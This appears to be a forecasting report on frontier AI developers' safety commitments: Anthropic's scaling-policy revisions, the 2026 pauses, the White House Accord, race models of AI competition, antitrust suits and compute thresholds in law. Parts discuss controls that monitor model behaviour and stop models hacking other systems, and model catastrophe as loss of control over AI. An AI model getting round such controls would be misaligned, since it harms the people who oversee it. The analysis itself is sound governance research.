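### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety policy, in September 2023. In early versions, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

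The company dropped that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. Semafor reports that one executive questioned whether unilateral commitments made sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers consider the change a broken promise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Some of its commitments depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. Other commitments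 aim to keep Anthropic in line with its industry-wide recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are following them too. In cases these commitments don't cover, it "would strongly consider pausing".

Most of the remaining firm promises are about procedure. Anthropic has promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. These promises constrain the company less than a promise to pause would, but they are easier to forecast and to score because outsiders can check whether the documents appear on time.

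Anthropic has revised the policy eight times in under three years, including four times between April and July 2026. The longest gap between versions was 13 months, so a forecast of the company's conduct more than a year ahead should assume that the policy's wording will change before then.

### The pauses of 2026

In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each said they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development. But both said that well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, would have to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. A forecaster who took these statements and the revised policies at face value would have expected no company to pause alone.

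OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted better security for its weights and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably behaves as intended, and that no incident prompted the delay.

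A forecaster would not have expected this from Anthropic's policy or its call for a joint pause. Amodei writes that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the policy's commitment to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead probably did not apply. The phrase "strongly consider pausing" allowed for a delay but did not indicate how likely one was. A forecaster who had concluded in February that Anthropic would no longer pause, and put the chance of a delay of a month or more in 2026 at 5%, would have a squared error of 0.95² = 0.90.

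Anthropic's past conduct and its disclosures to investors were more useful evidence. Amodei says the company had already held back its Mythos model from February to June, giving up much of a several-month lead. As Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, the company also told investors in its prospectus on 26 October that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so this disclosure was better evidence than an essay or a policy, and it came five weeks before the headlines.

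The same blog argues that outsiders cannot verify the pause, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when training begins. Outsiders will also have difficulty verifying a new rule that Amodei calls an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

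The delay was also short, and Anthropic kept releasing products. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the announcement but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably international coordination. The policies were a poor guide to pauses of a few weeks, which a company can make without losing its place at the frontier, but they may still be a good guide to whether a company would stop alone for a year.

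### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they agreed that companies at the frontier should have four layers of control:

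1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and use, and that stop them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that does its own check.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

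Hindustan Times reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign. The heads of the chip company AMD and the software company Palantir did not sign either. A missing signature is weak evidence about a company's record. Microsoft and Amazon both scored well above average in the study by Wang and colleagues, while xAI signed nearly three months after receiving an F.

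Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Companies face no penalties for ignoring it and do not have to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. The signatories have not agreed on a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's role and open to public verification. The four layers are more concrete than much of the 2023 text, but the public still has no way to check the results.

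The signatories have since accepted some deadlines, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for internal controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to have the board committee meet.

Companies will probably meet most of these deadlines, because hiring an auditor is cheap, visible and easy for the White House to ask about. A 90% chance for each company seems reasonable. If the six act independently, the chance that all of them hire an auditor on time is 0.9^6, or about 53%. It will be much harder to tell whether the auditors get enough access to find problems.

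### Ownership, control and legal duties

A company's structure determines who can stop a release, so it ought to help predict conduct. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the risks are acceptable. If their justification relies heavily on rivals posing similar risks, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. At OpenAI, leaders can override the internal safety advisory group. According to the Future of Life Institute, it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

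Corporate structure did not predict which companies would keep their pause pledges. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI, Zuckerberg controls Meta, Google DeepMind belongs to a listed company and Anthropic has its trust, yet all four weakened their pledges. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy after consulting the trust, so this safeguard works only if the people who run it want to keep the pledge. Structure may be more useful for predicting how suddenly a company's conduct can change. When one person controls a company, a forecaster should give more weight to that person's recent statements and less to the company's record.

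Selling shares to the public makes a developer's conduct easier to observe, as Anthropic's prospectus did, but it also brings in shareholders who may object to costly caution. Anthropic warned investors in the same prospectus that safety measures could slow the company relative to its competitors and reduce revenue.

Legal duties seem to influence what companies publish. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety policies as American and European compliance deadlines approached. California's law SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety policy, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns that much revenue in about eight minutes, so the fine alone is unlikely to determine whether a company goes ahead with a major release. It is also legally unclear what counts as a violation, which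 favours companies that write vague policies.

Stronger duties may follow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. If Congress passes one, the regulator's willingness to use that power will matter more to forecasts than anything the companies have promised. Even then, most measures in the strictest proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would take effect only after 18 months.

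### A forecast for a developer with no record

Suppose an American start-up releases its first frontier model in 2027, publishes the weights and makes the same 30 promises that companies made to the White House in 2023. It has no earlier models, no safety policy and little revenue. A regulator wants to know how many of the promises the company will have documented about 15 months later.

The companies that signed in September 2023 are a reasonable starting point. Wang and colleagues scored them a little over 15 months later, and they averaged 44.6%, or about 13 promises out of 30. But they include large, established companies such as IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce. Cohere, Stability AI and Inflection, which were start-ups building their own models, averaged 39%.

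If the newcomer makes only text models, it automatically satisfies the four promises about labelling audio and images, so the forecast should leave them out. The three start-ups averaged about eight of the other 26 promises, or 31%. Regulators, customers and outside raters expect more documentation than they did in 2024, which justifies adding perhaps two. The forecast is therefore 10 out of 26, or 38%, with an 80% interval of about 6 to 15. The two extra promises and the width of the interval are judgement calls.

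Regulators usually care more about particular promises than about the total. The estimates below use the rule of succession, as do the estimates for the neolabs.

| Promise | Record | Estimate for the newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 8 of 8 September 2023 signatories | 90% |
| Publish a frontier safety policy | 6 of 14 Seoul signatories outside the Forum | 44% |
| Document any protection of model weights | 0 of 8 September 2023 signatories | 10% |
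| Share safety information with government | 0 of 8 September 2023 signatories | 10% |

Once this company has published a model's weights, it matters less whether the company documents how it protects them, but that would still matter before release and for any model it keeps closed.

A forecaster can update the newcomer's chance of publishing a safety policy as soon as it does anything observable, such as answering or ignoring the Future of Life Institute's survey. Of the five companies in the 2026 index that have a policy, four answered the survey. Of the four without one, only Z.ai answered. The rule of succession gives a company with a policy a 5/7 chance of answering and a company without one a 2/6 chance, a ratio of about 2.1. If the newcomer answers, its odds of publishing a policy rise from 7:9 (44%) to 5:3 (63%). If it ignores the survey, the chance falls to 25%. Nine companies are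 a small sample, so the true effect could be much weaker.

Even a company with a policy may not publish its test results on time. Of the five companies in the index with policies, at least two, xAI and Google, have released a leading model without its model card. If the other three have always published on time, the estimate for the next company is 4/7, or 57%, and if they haven't, it is lower. Before the survey provides any evidence, the chance that the newcomer publishes a policy and then releases its test results with the model is therefore about 0.44 × 0.57, or 25%, at the higher estimate. A regulator who needs those results on release day should plan to require them by law or run the tests itself.

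## Allowing for the effect of competition on conduct

A start-up's chance of publishing a safety policy depends mostly on the start-up itself, but its decisions about speed, testing and release also depend on its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written this into their policies.

Suppose Lab A has a 60% chance of delaying a risky model if Lab B delays one, and a 10% chance if B does not. If B has a 30% chance of delaying, A's chance is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 25%. If competition from a new entrant then lowers B's chance to 15%, A's chance falls to 17.5%, although nothing about A has changed. A forecaster who looked only at A's promises and record would miss this drop. Economists and philosophers have built models of AI races that help estimate the direction of such effects and, less reliably, their size.

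### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins. Each of n teams has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its precaution, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's precaution is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

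The calculation is shortest when no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Suppose every team chooses s, and one of them then cuts its precautions by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and beating a rival whose AI would have worked is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs ε more risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain, s × e/µ, equals the cost, 1/n, which gives

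s = µ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it gives less weight to the disaster it would cause by winning carelessly.

The table applies the model's formulas with e = 0.5. When µ is 1, a team gains as much by dropping all its precautions as by going from the lowest possible skill to the highest. When µ is 5, the same increase in skill gains a team five times as much as dropping all its precautions.

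| Chance of disaster | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Teams know only their own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Teams know everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

In every column of the table, the danger is lowest when teams know no one's skill, including their own. When teams know everyone's skill, the leader takes only as much care as its margin over the second-place team allows, and that margin shrinks as more teams join. Adding teams reduces the danger in only one case, when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot. Weak teams cut corners when they know only their own skill, but if skill matters a lot, a weak team seldom beats four others.

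Frontier developers can see one another's benchmark scores, so the bottom row probably fits them best. But real developers react to each other all the time, which the model leaves out by having each team choose only once.

### How adding labs speeds up the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the paper's model, each lab chooses what share of its compute to devote to making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win.

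Going slower gives safety research more time, so in the baseline each month of delay removes some danger. The question is how much danger a month has to remove before a lab will accept it. For an industry under a common rule, the answer is the monthly discount rate r, because delay postpones everyone's profits but doesn't change who wins. For one of N racing labs it is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term is N × r because each lab counts only 1/N of the danger that its own research adds. The second is the value of taking the prize from rivals, which is worth nothing to the industry as a whole. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the total is about 8.3% a month, or 33 times the figure under a common rule.

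| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

If only one of the three labs slows to 0.06%, its rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of the one the common rule achieves. Gan concludes that the White House Accord would not slow the race in this model because it sets no limit on speed. Stricter safety requirements would help, but labs would partly offset them by doing more capability research. If every lab had to devote 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise their capability research to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall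 only to 54%.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors make the race more dangerous, but in their model firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts it towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off. UChicago Harris (2026) explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources makes the race safer below that critical number and more dangerous above it.

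The two models differ on whether competitors slow down when one company does. According to UChicago Harris, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, where N is the number of companies, a small slowdown by one makes its rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than N × (N − 2) times what each company would keep without it. That multiple is zero for two companies, three for three and fifteen for five. If the prize is smaller, rivals speed up. A promise by one company may therefore do less good as the number of companies grows.

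### Which results depend on the chosen numbers

The 18 months in Gan's table is an assumption taken, like the 75% chance of catastrophe, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan then set κ so that three racing labs would choose to spend half their compute on capability research. The model's own results are the comparisons with other cases, such as 69 months under a common rule.

These comparisons depend heavily on the assumed danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If that chance is below about 11.8%, or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs choose the assumed 50%. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, which would be below 11.8%, though the surveys did not ask about a full-speed takeoff.

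Labs can still race when the model stops fitting. Below 11.8%, discounting and the danger that labs ignore are enough to push them past 50% even without a prize. With a nine-month takeoff and κ at its original value, they race at the 95% maximum.

The effect of adding labs depends on a different assumption, that a new lab leaves the industry's total danger unchanged at any given research share. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, research shares can fall once there are more than three labs. Total danger still rises with each added lab, at least in Gan's calculations, which go up to five labs. Forecasters can therefore be moderately confident that more close rivals usually mean less caution, but they should not treat 69 months or 27% as real-world estimates.

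### Hidden capabilities

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and react to each other. Each develops at a speed between 0 and 1, while safety advances at a fixed speed g. Danger arises only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

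If the danger, measured as a rate per unit of time, is below (1 − g) × (α − β), there is no stable outcome in which the firms keep pace with safety. If it is above (1 − g) × α, keeping pace is stable and permanent racing is not. Between these limits, both keeping pace and permanent racing are stable. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.7, two identical firms might race forever or keep pace forever, depending on what each expects of the other. Even a forecaster who knew their profits and the true risk exactly could not tell which they would do, so evidence about what executives believe their rivals will do is especially valuable in that range.

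Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm can hide its progress for a time L before release, it can race unnoticed and build a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival responds. Pacing lasts only if L is short enough. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant danger, the longest tolerable delay is about 0.2 time units when the danger is 0.7 and about 0.6 when it is 0.9. The time unit is arbitrary, but the comparison shows that firms can tolerate more secrecy when they have more to fear from a race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay.

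This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who conclude that information is dangerous. In their model, though, teams can respond to what they learn only by choosing how much to skimp on safety. Real developers watch each other for years, which favours the newer model, but a leader who learns that its lead is small may still become less careful. Evaluators might avoid some of this problem by confirming that a lab is keeping to an agreed pace without publishing how capable its models are.

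### One developer can be enough

The number of developers also matters for a reason other than competition. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want what is best for everyone and who can each take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each judges the action's value with some error. A harmful action still happens if even one of them mistakenly thinks it is good, which is more likely in a larger group. In the late 1970s, for example, only four governments are thought to have known how to build a hydrogen bomb, and all had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive* magazine worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was doing harm.

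If each of N developers independently has a probability p of making a harmful release in a given year, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 5%, this is 23% for five developers and 54% for fifteen.

Developers' mistakes may not be independent, because developers might rely on the same flawed safety test or build on the same open-weight model. Suppose a shared mistake raises each developer's chance of a harmful release to 41% in one year out of ten, and the chance is 1% in other years. The average is still 5%, but the chance of at least one harmful release is lower than if the mistakes were independent.

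| How the decisions are related | Five developers | Fifteen developers |
|---|---|---|
| All make the same decision | 5% | 5% |
| A shared mistake one year in ten | 14% | 23% |
| Independent | 23% | 54% |
| Never more than one harmful release a year | 25% | 75% |

The last row would apply if one developer's mistake always made the others hold back in time. It contains the highest possible figure for each number of developers, and the first row contains the lowest.

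Shared mistakes also make several harmful releases in the same year more likely. With fifteen developers, the chance of three or more is about 4% if they act independently and 10% if they share the mistake. A regulator with only enough staff to handle one incident at a time might therefore prefer independent developers, even though they cause an incident more often.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become more reluctant to act alone as the group grows. In their example, where errors in judging the action's value have a standard deviation of 1, someone in a group of two should act only if the action seems worth at least 0.54. In a group of four, the threshold rises to 1. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights could similarly treat its rivals' decisions to withhold theirs as evidence of danger. A company that profits from publishing is less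 likely to do this, and its rivals may have withheld their weights for commercial reasons.

A pause that depends on every developer is also less likely to hold when there are more of them, because any one can break it. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of keeping to the pause, the chance that all of them do is 59% with five developers and 21% with fifteen.

### The case for more developers

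None of these models includes the main benefits of having many developers. If there are only two or three developers, then a few executives, or the governments with power over them, decide who can use the most capable AI and on what terms. If one developer fails or suffers a serious security breach, its customers have few alternatives. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect the incumbents' profits.

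Competitors also have a reason to look for each other's faults, as Anthropic employees did when they studied Z.ai's GLM-5.3. But this scrutiny would have to be very effective to offset the risk from adding more developers. If five independent developers each have a 5% chance of a harmful release, the chance of at least one such release is 23%. With fifteen developers, it stays at 23% only if each one's chance falls to 1.7%. Nobody has shown that competition cuts the risk per developer by two thirds, and the race models suggest that it usually raises that risk.

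Having more suppliers reduces the power of any one company, whether it uses that power well or badly. A customer that one developer refuses, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon, can go to another. People who worry most about concentrated power will see this as a benefit, but those more worried about misuse may not.

Full openness could remove the reason to race without reducing the number of labs. Gan shows that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so working faster would no longer help a lab win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so each would take account of all the danger its own work added. Labs would then slow to the same pace as under a common rule.

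This result does not apply to today's open-weight releases, because developers publish a finished AI model, often after offering it through an API, and can keep later research private. Gan points out that such delays and secrecy restore part of the incentive to race, and that foreign rivals could also use the published findings. The result also doesn't account for deliberate misuse of what labs publish, because the catastrophe being modeled is a loss of control over AI.

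### How the models compare with behaviour

Some evidence fits the models. The number of developers close to the top of Epoch AI's capability index grew between the end of 2024 and August 2026, and over roughly the same period four leading labs weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development in a signed statement, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. But the companies also had growing revenue to protect, and with only one history to look at, forecasters cannot separate the effect of that revenue from the effect of having more rivals.

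Researchers have also tested racing behaviour with human players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which each company advances one step in a safe round and 1.5 in an unsafe one. Unsafe rounds raise the chance of losing everything at the end, and the leader wins a prize. A player one step behind a safe rival needs two unsafe rounds to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) matched anonymous participants in a similar race and found that falling behind led people to choose the unsafe option. Executives have much more at stake and must also consider regulators and their reputations, so this result justifies expecting only slightly less caution from a developer that has just been overtaken.

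The individual pauses of 2026 are weaker evidence against the models than they seem, because even in Gan's model a short pause only slightly lowers a lab's chance of winning the prize. With κ = 7.5% a month, falling six weeks behind two equal rivals lowers that chance from 33% to about 31%. Labs in Gan's model also choose one research share for the whole takeoff period, so the model can't represent a temporary pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader sometimes pauses while its rival catches up.

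Rivals can also match a promise quickly when it requires little of them. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down and give independent evaluators employee-like access. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised the same access. His response was faster and more complete than the response to restraint in Gan's model, but his promise covered access rather than the pace of development.

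### Antitrust law as a limit on coordination

Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that these public exchanges were part of an illegal agreement to slow AI development, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover some safety conversations.

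The law firm Holland & Knight sees a significant legal risk in agreements to slow AI development. Its *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts could treat them as agreements to restrict output or innovation under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. A separate law on joint research gives only partial protection.

*SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in mid-November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case. The ruling did not decide whether the companies had made an illegal agreement. A few days earlier, non-profit groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in a California state court to freeze frontier development, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026). Three of the leading American labs and SpaceXAI are therefore defendants both in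 a case that alleges they slowed down together and in one that seeks to make them stop.

Even if the companies win the antitrust case, their lawyers will probably discourage them from discussing training schedules with rivals. A forecaster should therefore lower the estimated chance of a private agreement on speed, but leave the estimate for short delays by individual labs about the same. A law limiting every lab's speed would avoid the antitrust objection and come closest to Gan's common rule, but an American law would not bind Moonshot or Alibaba.

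## Setting compute thresholds when the developers are not known in advance

Whether a law limits the pace of development or only requires safety tests, it needs a criterion for which developers it covers. Legislators have to choose that criterion before they know who the developers will be. Most existing laws use training compute, sometimes with a revenue test that exempts smaller companies. Legislators could also set the compute threshold relative to the largest training run so far, or base coverage on what models can do or how much a company spends.

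### What the current laws cover

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on criteria that include parameter count, benchmark results and number of users.

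A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model passes the threshold, or once it knows that the model will. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the stricter category (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 52*).

The Commission's AI Office can demand information, impose fines and run its own evaluations, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, more than 30 of the recipients had not published detailed summaries of their training data, which are required for all general-purpose models.

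California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold ten times higher. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. Large ones must also publish a safety policy and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

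New York's RAISE Act originally applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but wrote that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments in March 2026 replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

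That change matters most for new entrants. A 10^26 FLOP run costs about $190 million at the rental price used earlier, so a start-up that completed one would have met the original spending test. Under the amended act, that start-up has only the basic duties until the year after its revenue passes $500 million. Reflection, for example, rents enough chips to train such a model, but its 2027 revenue will probably be far below $500 million. If Nvidia bought Reflection, Nvidia's revenue would count too, and Reflection would have the full duties for the same model.

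New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement naming their main owners before they develop or deploy a frontier model in the state. Illinois has passed a similar law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its safety-policy and audit duties start a year later. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that all three state laws apply to out-of-state developers if people in the state can use their models.

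No federal law overrides these state laws. On 2 December 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. An executive order of December 2025 directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court but does not repeal them.

The main bill that could override state rules is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Its original text would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that under a revised summary released on 19 November, stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill lapses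 in early January unless Congress passes it first, and that Democrats will then control both chambers.

| Law | Lower tier | Higher tier | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All general-purpose models | Above 10^25 FLOP, or designated | The Commission, by delegated act |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Also over $500 million revenue in a year | The legislature, after yearly advice from a state agency |
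| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Above 10^26 | Also over $500 million revenue in a year | The legislature, after yearly advice from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Above 10^26 | Two tiers, based on revenue and AI spending over three years | A Commerce Department official, upwards only |

The bill's middle tier starts at $50 million of revenue and $1 billion of AI spending, and its top tier at $5 billion and $10 billion. A company has to meet both tests, so a start-up with no revenue stays in the lowest tier however much it spends.

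### The case for counting compute

*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that compute is a good target because it correlates strongly with capability among models of the same type. Compute is also fairly easy to define and verify. Because the largest training runs are expensive, a compute threshold automatically exempts small developers.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known academic case for compute thresholds in 2024. They pointed out that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, so regulators can act before a dangerous model exists. But they recommended using compute only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination, not to determine which safeguards a model needs.

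A compute threshold is especially useful to a legislator who cannot predict who the developers will be, because it doesn't require a list of names. A lab founded next year would become a frontier developer under SB 53 on the first day of a sufficiently large training run, even if no forecaster had heard of it.

### Where compute and danger come apart

Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini soon became an example. Ball and Ramakrishnan note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that it was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP but could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Reasoning models also improve when given more time to reason, and a training threshold does not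 count the compute used for that reasoning.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that regulators will find AI progress harder to anticipate if pretraining stops being its main source. Larger pretraining runs needed scarce chips and energy, which governments could track, and gave roughly predictable gains in capability.

Post-training also weakens the link between compute and capability, because a FLOP of reinforcement learning may add much more capability than a FLOP of pretraining, or much less. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan cited estimates that post-training took 10% to 20% of a model's training compute. For Reflection's Beam, reinforcement learning took more compute than pretraining even on the lower estimate. The California and New York laws count this compute, so a developer can't avoid them by moving work from one stage to the other, but their thresholds count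 a FLOP from either stage the same.

Developers and regulators also have to agree on which compute to count. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to generate its training data with an older model. The total is above 10^26 only if the compute used to generate the data counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about runs restarted after failing and models that keep learning after release. They warn that states could answer these questions differently, so that the same model is covered in one state and exempt in another.

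Distillation is the hardest case for a compute threshold, because the small model's training compute is a poor measure of what it learned from the large one. The original RAISE Act, in the earlier text from the New York State Senate, counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too. The Mondaq article on the act gives a minimum compute cost of $5 million for these distilled models. But the act's duties fell only on developers that had spent $100 million on compute, so the clause would not have covered a small independent lab. The March 2026 amendments removed the clause.

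The EU's approach is broader at the lower tier. A smaller variant still counts as general-purpose if its developer made it from a larger model that does, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

These objections are strongest against using compute to measure danger. They are weaker against using it to identify the very largest developers, which still do the largest runs. But they are serious for followers such as Moonshot, which can match slightly older frontier models with far less compute.

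### Testing capability directly

A rule could cover any model that passes a test of dangerous abilities, such as building exploits without help, instead of using compute as a proxy. The EU AI Act already contains a version of this idea, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have CAISI develop a definition based on capabilities and update it over time.

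Regulators can test a model for dangerous abilities only once it exists and they have access to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that these abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that experts still disagree about which results should cause concern. They also think a capability trigger would discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring new duties. Regulators could reduce this problem by running the tests themselves, but they would need staff and access to the models.

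### Regulating the company instead

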